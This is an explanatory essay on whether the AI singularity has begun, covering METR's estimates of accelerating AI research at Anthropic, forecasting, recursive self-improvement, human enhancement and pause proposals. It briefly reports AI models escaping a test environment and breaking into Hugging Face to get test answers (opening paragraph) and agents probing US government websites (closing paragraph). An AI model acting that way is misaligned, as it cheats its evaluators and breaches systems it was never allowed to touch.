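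Of the people whose replies Shivam collects, only Barrat agreed with Altman. He said AI had "slipped from our control", and his evidence was an incident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, the Cambridge computer scientist Jon Crowcroft blamed incompetent security. They could both be right, since the models exploited poor security. But none of the schools defines the singularity as a single failure of containment.

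Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined "singularity", so he tested several definitions himself. He found that people can still switch the machines off and predict some of what is coming, that they haven't merged with AI, and that no machine comes close to the one Good described. He was right to take the definitions one at a time, because each needs different evidence, and much of that evidence has appeared since he wrote.

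### Is AI improving faster than its old trend?

Kurzweil's school expects rapid progress all the time, so rapid progress alone can't show that the singularity has begun. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that, from any point on an exponential curve, things look "impossibly steep in front of you and irrelevantly flat behind you". A better test is whether AI is improving faster than its earlier trend.

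The best evidence comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Its staff worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's findings. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

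METR's main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic may therefore have been catching up with its rivals, or it may tune its models less closely to the tests.

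The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, by a different route. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports Ord's objection that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Suppose scores used to rise by 10 points a year and rose by 19 in the last year. If the larger run accounts for 5 of those points, the underlying pace is 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old one. With only a year of data, it is hard to tell a jump from a lasting change of pace. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR did not rely mainly on these scores, which were the part of its analysis that Anthropic allowed it to publish.

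METR reached its own conclusions and took no payment, but it worked from Anthropic's records, most of which outsiders can't check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) carries a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Public models give a weaker signal, and thezvi accepts that someone looking only at those could see a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace. However, the economist Karthik Tadepalli set out to cast doubt on METR's result using public data and said he came away convinced.

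METR's best-known public measure can't settle the matter. It estimates how long the tasks that an AI system completes half the time would take a human. Shivam gives about four minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and roughly twelve hours by early 2026. But Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's confidence interval for the later model, Claude Opus 4.6, runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the tasks are unrealistic, since a computer can score them and mistakes are rarely penalized. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warned that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D were getting harder to measure.

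AI progress has therefore probably sped up, most clearly at Anthropic. This fits the core claim that change is accelerating. It fits the strong claim less well, because that claim relies on a smooth curve to make dates predictable, and the pace changed suddenly in October 2025. The speedup also does not meet Kurzweil's own definition of the singularity, which requires people to have expanded their minds by merging with AI.

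### Are forecasts failing more often?

For those who define the singularity as a prediction horizon, the relevant evidence is how accurately informed people forecast events. Several recently underestimated the pace of change. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies risks from AI, had predicted that AI would speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and now says he was seriously wrong. thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) describes experts who think superintelligence could arrive as soon as next year.

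Even the evidence for skepticism has quickly become outdated. Live Science cited ARC-AGI, a test of learning new skills, on which the best model had scored 30.2 percent on July 24, while humans generally score close to 100. In early September, the organization that runs the test gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 62.7 percent under its standard conditions.

However, some forecasts predicted progress too early. Marcus notes that Musk promised AGI by 2025. There is also a selection effect, since people who were badly surprised by METR's findings had more reason to write about them than people whose forecasts held up.

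Forecasters can correct an error that always runs in the same direction. *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project moved its timeline forward by five months and cited METR's findings as its biggest new piece of evidence. The project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, had placed a similar research speed-up in early 2027, only a few months late. If people were losing the ability to foresee events, we should expect larger errors in both directions, and new evidence should reduce them less.

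Informed people now disagree widely about the near future, but this is weak evidence of a new horizon, because participants in Hanson's 1998 symposium disagreed about as widely. Shlegeris sees about a one in three chance that companies will build superintelligence within a year, whereas Marcus thinks it most likely won't arrive this decade.

### Does AI's work on AI sustain itself?

An intelligence explosion requires AI to cause the speed-up and the speed-up to keep growing. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration and a smaller share of the acceleration in late 2025. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace and AI supplies 80 percent of the increase, the company would move at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI makes its progress about two-thirds faster.

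Anthropic's own research automation index also shows AI doing more of the work. Claude led almost none of the company's AI research early in 2026 and about a quarter by August, under human supervision. thezvi reports that the document published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives 1.7 for the later Haiku 5.5, and explains that METR's 1.9 is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. These numbers alone don't show that the pace is still rising.

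The most striking figure is also the least reliable. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports that in informal polls, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considers this very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into their answers. In May, METR (2026) had also criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing.

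Even if the staff are right, the tasks that AI doesn't speed up would limit how much faster the company could work. If AI makes 55 percent of the work 12 times faster and each step waits for the one before, a 100-day project takes 45 + 55/12, or about 50 days, so the company finishes projects only about twice as fast.

Doubling the pace is also not enough for an explosion. Rodriguez imagines Anthropic making what used to be two years' progress in one year, then the same amount in six months, three months and six weeks. The periods after the first year would add up to one more year, a finite total like that of the halving times in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay. The table shows how much the outcome depends on whether each period is half as long as the last.

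| Length of each period compared with the last | Next period | Time until the model reaches infinity, after the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 6 months | 1 year |
| 90 percent | 10.8 months | 9 years |
| 100 percent | 12 months | Never |

METR's data cover only the first step, from two years to about one, and something other than AI caused part of it. We can't tell from them which row comes next. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its view several times during the assessment and isn't confident in the conclusion.

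Anthropic redacted the evidence on bottlenecks, along with other material. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions as a way to avoid giving others a roadmap for going faster. That is a sensible reason, but it means the public can't check the evidence that bears most directly on whether an explosion is likely.

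People also still do work that the feedback loop needs. METR learned that AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. In one experiment Anthropic reported, Claude agents closed 97 percent of a performance gap, compared with 23 percent for two researchers working for about a week. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Anthropic acknowledged that its models were still much worse at choosing their own goals, and wrote that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable".

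Anthropic's early-warning threshold is two years of progress in one year. In August it put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", and METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it has crossed it. This is a reason for more caution, but a company could cross the threshold and then stay at twice its old pace for years.

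Google gives less detail. *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. Brin's quote includes no measurement, so it shows only that a second company claims its models help build their successors.

### Has the world economy changed speed?

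Hanson's definition is much harder to meet. World output still takes about two decades to double. Even in the slowest version of his next growth mode, it would double every four years, which requires growth of about 19 percent a year.

The AI companies are growing far faster than that. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading ones, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year by May 2026. He attributes the acceleration to Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic was growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold.

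Combined growth can accelerate even when each part grows at a constant rate. If one company earns $9 billion and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third. One of Hanson's growth modes can overtake another in the same way.

The AI companies are still too small to have much effect on world growth. Revenue of $100 billion would be less than a thousandth of world output. Eightfold growth in a year would add at most about 0.7 percentage points to world growth, and less after subtracting what the companies buy from others. A new growth mode could therefore begin some time before economists could see it in world output.

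Employment doesn't yet show clearly whether a new growth mode has started, either. ABC News describes thousands of recent job cuts that employers attributed to AI. Marcus cites a report in *The Wall Street Journal* that some executives now want more staff because of AI's costs and limitations. Both could happen during an ordinary change in technology.

### Does a superintelligence already exist?

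Musk made a different claim on November 22, two days after the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers. Musk responded that superintelligence had undeniably arrived and welcomed people to the singularity, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026).

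The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. This is a good objection to the claim that machines can do everything people can, but it is less decisive against superintelligence as the schools usually define it. A mind could outdo the best humans at intellectual work and still be bad at controlling a car or robot.

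A better objection is that mathematics is only one kind of intellectual work. In *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, Bauschard (2026) also cites other announcements from the same week, including rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in computer science and a proposal about quantum gravity. Experts can take a long time to check such work. They did confirm an earlier result from July, when someone found a counterexample to the decades-old Jacobian conjecture with help from an Anthropic model. But Seth finds AI much weaker at commonsense reasoning than at coding or proofs. In the summer, Marcus counted at most two AI successes on a list of ten tasks, which includes writing Oscar-caliber screenplays and making Nobel-caliber discoveries. The latest results might raise his count, but they don't show superhuman ability at nearly everything.

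### The results by definition

| Definition | Test | Evidence by late November 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | AI improves faster than its earlier trend | Independent estimate from Anthropic's data: 1.9 times the old pace; with all developers, 1.4 | Progress has probably sped up, but Kurzweil's merger hasn't happened |
| Prediction horizon | Informed forecasts fail more often and become harder to correct | Several forecasters expected too little, then revised their dates | Not shown |
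| Intelligence explosion | AI's work on AI keeps raising the pace | METR attributes most of the current speed-up to AI; by Anthropic's own count, Claude leads about a quarter of its research | Feedback has begun; nobody has shown that it sustains itself |
| Emergence of superintelligence | AI outdoes the best humans at nearly all intellectual work | Striking results in mathematics; at most two of ten tasks by Marcus's summer count | Not met |
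| New growth mode | The world economy's doubling time falls sharply | World output still takes about two decades to double | Not met |

### Why the figures don't settle it

Two people can accept every number in the table and expect the same events, yet disagree about whether the singularity has started because they define its beginning differently. One may say it began when AI first did a substantial part of the work of improving AI, while the other may wait until AI can do that work without people.

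Other disagreements are factual but depend on what happens next. Calling something the start of an intelligence explosion implies that an explosion will follow. If progress keeps speeding up, historians may date the singularity to October 2025. If it slows down, the same months will look like an unusually good year for one company. Seth thinks people will recognize the singularity only in hindsight, and for this definition he is probably right. Even an agreed test may not settle the question. *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) describes two South African experts who agreed on the test and still reached different verdicts.

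Some disputes are about the present and could be settled sooner. Independent researchers with access to the redacted data could check whether Anthropic is moving at 1.4 or 2 times its old pace, and how much of the increase comes from AI. They could also measure work that is harder to grade. METR warns that its index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate progress, but it could also understate it. Rodriguez notes that AI's scores on mathematics tests have not begun rising much faster, even though AI has been solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

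The most useful evidence will be how long Anthropic takes to make the next two years' worth of progress. If it takes about six months and AI causes most of the gain, the case for an explosion will be much stronger. If it takes another full year, the feedback will have made research faster without making it keep accelerating. Altman could say we are in the singularity either way, because his version has no threshold to meet.

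## Machines first or enhanced humans first

People who think the singularity has begun point almost entirely to machines in data centers. Many Singularitarians had hoped it would begin instead with intelligence amplification, which means raising human intelligence with interfaces, drugs, genetics or networks. They thought this would be easier or safer than building a separate machine mind.

### Vinge's easier road

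In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that amplifying human intelligence was very likely "a much easier road" to superhuman intelligence than AI. Evolution has already solved the hardest design problems in humans, so he expected improving a working mind to be easier than finding out what a mind is and then building one. He also thought amplification was already happening, mostly without its developers noticing. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

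Vinge didn't want to cut AI research, but he wanted people to see that work on networks and interfaces could be just as momentous. He suggested several projects:

- programs that add human intuition to problems people usually leave to machines, such as searching a huge range of possible solutions for the best one;
- art tools that merge the abilities of artist and computer;
- chess tournaments open to teams of humans and computers;
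- interfaces that free people from sitting in front of a screen;
- decision software that takes guidance from its user as well as giving it;
- office networks that make a team more capable than its members;
- use of the whole internet as a combined human and machine tool, which he thought might reach the singularity before anything else.

Chess provided a clear test of his idea. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computer help. But chess programs kept improving, and a human partner now adds little or nothing to the best of them. Human-machine teams may therefore be only a stage on the way to machines that don't need human help. Chess has fixed rules, however, and people still contribute a great deal to work that requires choosing which problem to solve.

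Vinge was less sure that amplification was safe. One of his early readers pointed out that enhancing individuals would create a "rather sinister elite". Vinge added that millions of years of evolution have taught humans to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one "with a kernel based on fang and talon". This is a good reason to be wary of enhanced humans, but it does little to justify trusting machines, because evolution also gave people affection for their children and friends, which a machine built from scratch would start without.

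### Joining the machines

Kurzweil thinks merging with machines will prevent a contest with them, because they will be part of us. Elon Musk has given a similar reason for Neuralink, the brain-implant company he co-founded in 2016. At the company's first public presentation, in 2019, he argued that even a harmless superintelligence would leave people behind, and that a fast enough link to the brain would let them come along.

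This assumes that the human part of the combined mind stays in charge. If the artificial part is millions of times more capable, as Kurzweil predicts for 2045, its goals would shape what the combined mind does far more than the person's would. Someone would still have to work out how to give a machine good goals, and failing would leave a machine with bad goals inside a person's head.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the link could be ready in time. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare enhanced humans to cyborg horses. Engineers could in principle build a horse that keeps up with a racing car, but nobody who started twenty years before Ford's Model T would have finished in time. They add that people can already get information into the brain quickly by looking at a screen. An implant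 that loaded knowledge faster than reading would have to fit it into a person's existing beliefs and skills, and scientists don't know how the brain stores those.

### The bird and the 747

Yudkowsky had made much the same argument when he still hoped to build a superintelligence himself. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he compared enhancing humans to enlarging a bird or fitting it with jet engines, and predicted that it would be easier "to build a 747 from scratch".

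He began with a deliberately extreme plan, in which technicians emulate a human brain, as with Hanson's ems, and slowly upgrade the emulation before anyone builds an AI. Running the emulation would take far more computing power than the brain itself has. Scanning the brain would probably require advanced nanotechnology, and upgrading the emulation would require a detailed understanding of how brains produce intelligence. Anyone with that computing power, technology and understanding could build an AI sooner.

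Yudkowsky thought milder enhancement would be safer but not powerful enough to matter. Caffeine may help some people think, but it won't make anyone much smarter than Einstein, so it might be better to put the same effort into finding a living genius to work on the problem. Stronger enhancement could drive people insane, because brains evolved to work within narrow limits, and even a change in the balance of neurotransmitters can trigger schizophrenia. An enhanced person with bad intentions might also be creative enough to build a self-improving AI. Yudkowsky granted that a kind human already has the moral complexity that engineers would have to build into an AI. But he thought engineers could design an AI with safety margins, which the brain did not evolve to have.

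Yudkowsky also worried about delay. Regulators might forbid the experiments, and even geniuses take years to learn their subject. He cited a rule of thumb that outstanding work in any field takes at least ten years of practice. Mozart began composing symphonies as a small child but took another thirteen years to write outstanding ones. Yudkowsky therefore saw little to gain by leaving Friendly AI to enhanced humans. His work would do no harm if they arrived first, and waiting for them could be fatal if AI came sooner. He did not claim much confidence in this and said he might change jobs if someone found an easier and safer way to enhance people.

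He was right that AI would come before enhanced humans, but partly wrong about how. He thought nobody could build AI without first understanding intelligence, just as nobody could build a 747 without understanding flight. Companies have since built very capable AI systems by training them, without understanding how they work. That removed the main safety advantage he had claimed for machines, because nobody can design safety margins into a system they don't understand.

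### Why Yudkowsky now wants smarter humans

Yudkowsky now supports making humans smarter first, a route he once passed over. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from If Anyone Builds It, he and Soares say that the alignment problem, how to make an AI pursue the goals its builders intend, doesn't look unsolvable. But they think it is beyond today's researchers, who aren't smart enough to judge reliably whether a solution works. These researchers may be confident in one, but medieval alchemists were just as sure that they knew how to make gold.

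People one or two steps smarter than Einstein or John von Neumann might do better at alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that such people would notice when they were rationalizing, and would expect an idea to work only when it would. They point out that Einstein worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before anyone could check it against clocks on satellites. Alignment researchers would also need to reach the right answer before they could test it because, in Yudkowsky's view, nobody gets a second try.

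This relies heavily on intelligence. Einstein also spent his last thirty years on a unified theory that never worked, and von Neumann favored a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Two examples prove little, but they suggest that brilliant people can be confidently wrong, and that even smarter researchers might be too.

Yudkowsky has hardly changed his mind about how fast enhancement can progress, and he uses the cyborg horse to make the same point as the bird, but his opinion of the alternative has changed completely. In 2008 he compared enhanced humans with an AI that careful people would design. He now compares them with AIs that companies train in a hurry, and he no longer thinks that he or anyone else alive can design a safe one.

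He also asks less of the enhanced humans than he did in 2008. They would only need to be smart enough to solve alignment, so they would keep ordinary human brains and feelings and run less risk of losing their sanity. He and Soares admit that such a group might try to seize power. The two men would choose visibly altruistic people, raise their intelligence slowly, and put them in a well-designed institution.

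Finally, his plan now begins with a worldwide halt to frontier AI, which would remove the time pressure that worried him in 2008. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the enhanced researchers "years or decades" and rules them out as a way to survive 2028 or 2032. In the LessWrong discussion *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, one participant still expects present-day researchers to solve alignment, if anyone does, but thinks it would be a pity to get a pause and have no plan for using it.

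### Would smarter people make AI safer?

More geniuses could also mean more people building dangerous AI. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025), who works on human enhancement, addresses this objection and admits that he supports enhancement partly because Yudkowsky does. He also uses the reversal test, arguing that making people less intelligent would not lower the risk from AI and that today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so making people more intelligent would probably lower that risk.

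His critics can reject the opening premise. If clever people drive AI progress, a less clever humanity would build AI more slowly and might be safer for a while.

tsvibt has a better argument, which is that good outcomes usually take more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient, but only a surgeon knows where to cut and what to do next. AI researchers can also learn to make systems more powerful by trial and error, whereas making a superintelligence safe may require getting it right without a trial. Extra intelligence should therefore help safety more than it helps the race. He adds that smarter researchers would find the danger harder to ignore, though he concedes that even very smart people can talk themselves into false beliefs. Many of the ablest people in the field now build AI while warning that it could kill everyone, so seeing the danger is clearly not always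 enough to make someone stop.

Yudkowsky's plan for enhanced humans starts with people who are already kind, so it doesn't depend on his old assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. But tsvibt's hope that smarter researchers would refuse to build AI is fairly close to that assumption.

### What brain implants can do

Implants have given some paralyzed people considerable independence. Neuralink put its first device, with 1,024 electrodes, into a patient in January 2024. The company reported 12 people with implants in September 2025 and 21 in its trials by January 2026. Participants move a cursor by thinking, at up to about 8 to 10 bits per second. In 2023, researchers in San Francisco decoded a paralyzed woman's attempted speech at 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation. At about one bit per letter, a common estimate for English, that is also about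 8 bits per second.

In 1993 Vinge thought a connection of 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients. Implants still deliver only about a tenth of that. He thought a connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but only with an enormous number of precisely placed electrodes. Adding such a connection in addition to the brain's existing senses would be much harder. He suggested that the electrodes might have to be in place while the embryo's brain was forming, and proposed animal experiments.

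No implant has made a healthy person more intelligent, and a faster connection between brain and computer might not do so either. The Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister have estimated that people type, play games and solve puzzles at only about 10 bits per second. If so, the main limit is probably the brain itself rather than its connection to a computer.

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, tsvibt sees a similar problem, which is that nobody knows how to write software that would do useful thinking for a brain. He has more hope for implants that connect distant areas of a brain, or the brains of two people, because neurons can already make use of other neurons. He guesses that linking areas within one brain would take more than a million connections to have a major effect. Current implants have fewer than 10,000, and their electrodes kill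 more neurons than they record.

Going from 1,024 electrodes to a million takes ten doublings. The number of neurons that scientists can record at once has historically doubled about every seven years, and at that rate ten doublings would take 70 years. Neuralink announced a much faster target in 2025: more than 25,000 channels per implant by 2028. If it met that target and kept up the pace, it would reach a million around 2034, but it would still have to show that the connections improved anyone's thinking.

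### Embryos and the length of a generation

Parents who use in vitro fertilization can already pay a company to rank their embryos by expected intelligence. The company uses a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of many genetic variants. tsvibt cites a score that explains just over 12 percent of the variation in IQ. The average gain from choosing the best embryo is then:

gain = 15 × √0.12 × √½ × E

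One standard deviation of IQ is 15 points. The factor √½ accounts for siblings differing less in their genes than strangers do. E is how far above the average the highest of several random draws should be, in standard deviations.

| Embryos to choose from | E | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 9.2 |

These estimates are probably too high, since the scores predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Ehud Karavani and colleagues, 2019) estimated a gain of about 2.5 points with the weaker scores of the time. Even a five-point gain for every child would nearly triple the number who score above 145. But very few parents use embryo screening for this purpose, and it wouldn't produce anyone more intelligent than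 Einstein.

tsvibt wants something much stronger, which is to create many people seven standard deviations above average. That is about one person in a trillion, so probably nobody like this has ever lived. He would start with a cell whose polygenic score is ten standard deviations above average. Multiplying by √0.12 gives a gain of about 3.5 standard deviations, or roughly 50 IQ points. A child of average parents would then be about one in 4,000, which is exceptional but far short of his target. Parents who were already brilliant, or better scores, could close some of the gap. The estimate also assumes that the variants keep adding up in combinations that no living person has.

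No laboratory can yet do this safely. The cell would also need the right chemical marks on its DNA, which control which genes are active as an embryo develops. tsvibt considers getting these marks right the main unsolved problem. He also notes that the child can't consent. A child designed to solve alignment might prefer to become a musician or work at an AI company.

Even with perfect technology, an enhanced child conceived today would not turn 25 until about 2052. Editing genes in adults' brains would avoid the wait, and tsvibt's optimistic limit for the gain in intelligence is two or three standard deviations. But many of the relevant genes act in childhood, and doctors are a long way from being able to try such editing. In 2025 a team in Philadelphia treated a baby with a custom gene editor that corrected one mutation in his liver, but raising intelligence would mean changing many genes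 throughout the brain.

AI has advanced far faster than human enhancement. In the two years after Neuralink's first implant, the length of tasks that AI could complete, as measured by METR, grew from minutes to hours. Marcus doubts that superintelligence will arrive this decade, but even by the decade's end, a child conceived today would be only about three.

Enhancement of any kind is therefore unlikely to produce researchers smarter than today's best within ten years. If companies build superintelligence in that time, enhanced humans will have had no part in making it safe. They could matter if AI progress stalls or governments stop it for several decades, but only if someone also solves the remaining biological problems.

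### Would you survive the merger?

Schneider's objection to merging would apply even if the technology worked. In the passage Fortune quotes, she warns that chips that replace parts of the brain might do the same work without supporting consciousness. Even if they did support it, after enough changes "the person who remains may not even be you".

The best reply to the worry about identity comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which argues that what matters in survival is a chain of overlapping memories, intentions and character traits, and that these connections come in degrees. A woman of sixty has little in common with herself at six, yet nobody thinks the girl died. Enhancement may likewise be no more like death than growing up is, if it is slow enough for people to absorb each change.

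This reply is weakest for the merger Kurzweil predicts. A child's mind doesn't become a million times larger in a decade or two, and someone whose human memories were a tiny fraction of their mind might have little reason to care about them. The reply also doesn't help if the chips lack consciousness, since nobody would be there to enjoy the memories. Chalmers argues that this is unlikely. If surgeons replaced neurons one at a time with chips that did exactly the same job, the patient would go on insisting that colors looked as vivid as ever, and it would be very strange if they had faded without the patient noticing. But the patient would say the same thing whether or not the colors had faded, so the operation couldn't settle the question for observers.

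The researchers Yudkowsky and Soares hope for would run much less of this risk, because they would need only a modest increase in intelligence and could keep their own neurons. Embryo selection would avoid the risk, because an embryo has no earlier self to lose.

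## Hasten, steer or stop

Some Singularitarians want to make humans smarter before anyone builds smarter-than-human AI, but this would take decades, and AI companies are moving faster than that. The schools disagree more sharply about whether AI can be delayed that long, and whether the delay would be worthwhile, than about any forecast. Since 2023, public appeals to pause, prohibit or slow AI have forced many of them to take a position.

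### The six-month letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to human survival, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the developers didn't agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, with independent audits. The letter also asked for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, and liability for harm. It gathered 31,810 signatures.

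Elon Musk signed the letter without expecting it to work. In June he told a conference in France that he had wanted to say "for the record" that there should be a pause, as Mollman (2023) reports in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*. He thought a good outcome was most likely, and wanted strong regulation to reduce the chance of a bad one. He also registered a new AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter. Someone can sincerely want everyone to stop and still compete when nobody does, but signing on those terms requires very little sacrifice.

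Kurzweil didn't sign. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models* (Kurzweil, 2023), he objected that "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague to be practical, and that anyone who paused might fall far behind companies or countries that didn't. He also pointed to AI's benefits in medicine, education and renewable energy, and thought more tailored measures could address the signers' worries. He had given Bill Joy much the same answer. The vagueness had a technical fix, unlike the problem of falling behind. The European Union's AI Act, which followed in 2024, sets stricter duties for models that take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train.

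Goertzel (2023) argues in *Don't Shut Down AI Development* that the letter was aimed at the wrong machines, because large language models can't make big leaps beyond their training data and so cannot become AGI. He says a model trained only on music from before 1900 would never invent jazz. He relies on Max More's "proactionary principle", under which people who want to restrict a technology should weigh the evidence of harm against all the downsides of the restriction, including lost opportunities. The principle would allow a ban on a 3D printer designed to make bombs from kitchen ingredients, but not a ban on all 3D printers just because some can print guns. Goertzel instead wanted developers of open, decentralized AGI to outpace the big companies.

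Two of More's arguments are in tension. He warns that China could overtake the United States in language models during a pause, but this matters much less if language models are a dead end. His claim about creative leaps has also become weaker since an Anthropic model helped refute the Jacobian conjecture, although the person who used the model may have supplied some of the insight. More's principle works best when a technology gives some warning through small failures, and Yudkowsky's central argument is that superintelligence may not.

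Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter was "understating the seriousness of the situation", though he preferred a six-month pause to none. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), an article for *Time*, he reasoned that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its current abilities, and that making superintelligence safe could easily take half as long. He wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, and a ceiling on the computing power used in training that would be lowered as training methods became more efficient. He also wanted countries in the agreement to be willing to bomb any large cluster of AI chips built by a country outside it.

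In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, one participant agreed that the plan made sense for someone who put the chance of doom above 99 percent, but called it "absolutely insane" for anyone who put it below 20 percent, because it risked a nuclear war. Another recalled that Israel had bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria without starting a war, and a third replied that neither country had nuclear weapons. Even at odds below 20 percent, a treaty that removed a 15 percent chance of extinction and added a 5 percent chance of nuclear war would still be worth making. It is harder to judge whether the treaty would remove the danger or only move the research somewhere secret.

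All four men expected superhuman AI, but how fast they expected it to develop doesn't predict whether they wanted to hasten, steer or stop it. In the same essay, Goertzel rejects Kurzweil's sixteen-year gap between human-level AI and the singularity because he thinks an AGI as good as a smart human at computer science would need at most a few years to redesign itself radically. He expected a faster takeoff than Kurzweil but was no more willing to pause.

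No pause followed. Max Tegmark, who organized the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected companies to stop, and that executives were caught in a "race to the bottom". The letter's less drastic requests had more success for a while. In October 2023 President Biden ordered American companies to report their largest training runs, and in November Britain held an international summit on AI safety and set up an institute to test models. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

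### From a prohibition to a slower pace

The Future of Life Institute's next big appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, had no time limit. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can build it safely and "strong public buy-in". The institute counts 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as for its 2023 letter. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had thought the first letter made no sense because the research would continue in China, but he signed this one. Musk was not among the prominent signatories.

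This version avoids some of the earlier objections, since it leaves existing AI and its uses in medicine alone. But its limit is harder to identify in advance. A company knows before it starts a training run whether the run will be larger than GPT-4's, but not whether it will produce superintelligence, especially if AI systems do much of the research.

The statement includes most of what Yudkowsky and Soares want, but not the treaty and chip monitoring that they think would make a prohibition work. Kurzweil expects people to become superintelligent themselves, so a prohibition that covered enhanced humans would forbid the singularity he hopes for. The requirement of public support would let humans veto their successors, which Sutton thinks no species is entitled to do. No government has adopted the prohibition.

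Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading AI company Anthropic, made a more modest request in "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on September 12, 2026. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first. Altman agreed and promised to match that commitment, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. Goertzel rejected the call.

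Agreement came easily partly because the one firm promise did not slow anyone down. METR estimated that Anthropic was moving at about twice its old pace when Amodei published his essay. But the Associated Press reported in late September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed American government websites. So a company can pause without waiting for its rivals, at least when its own systems' behavior alarms it.

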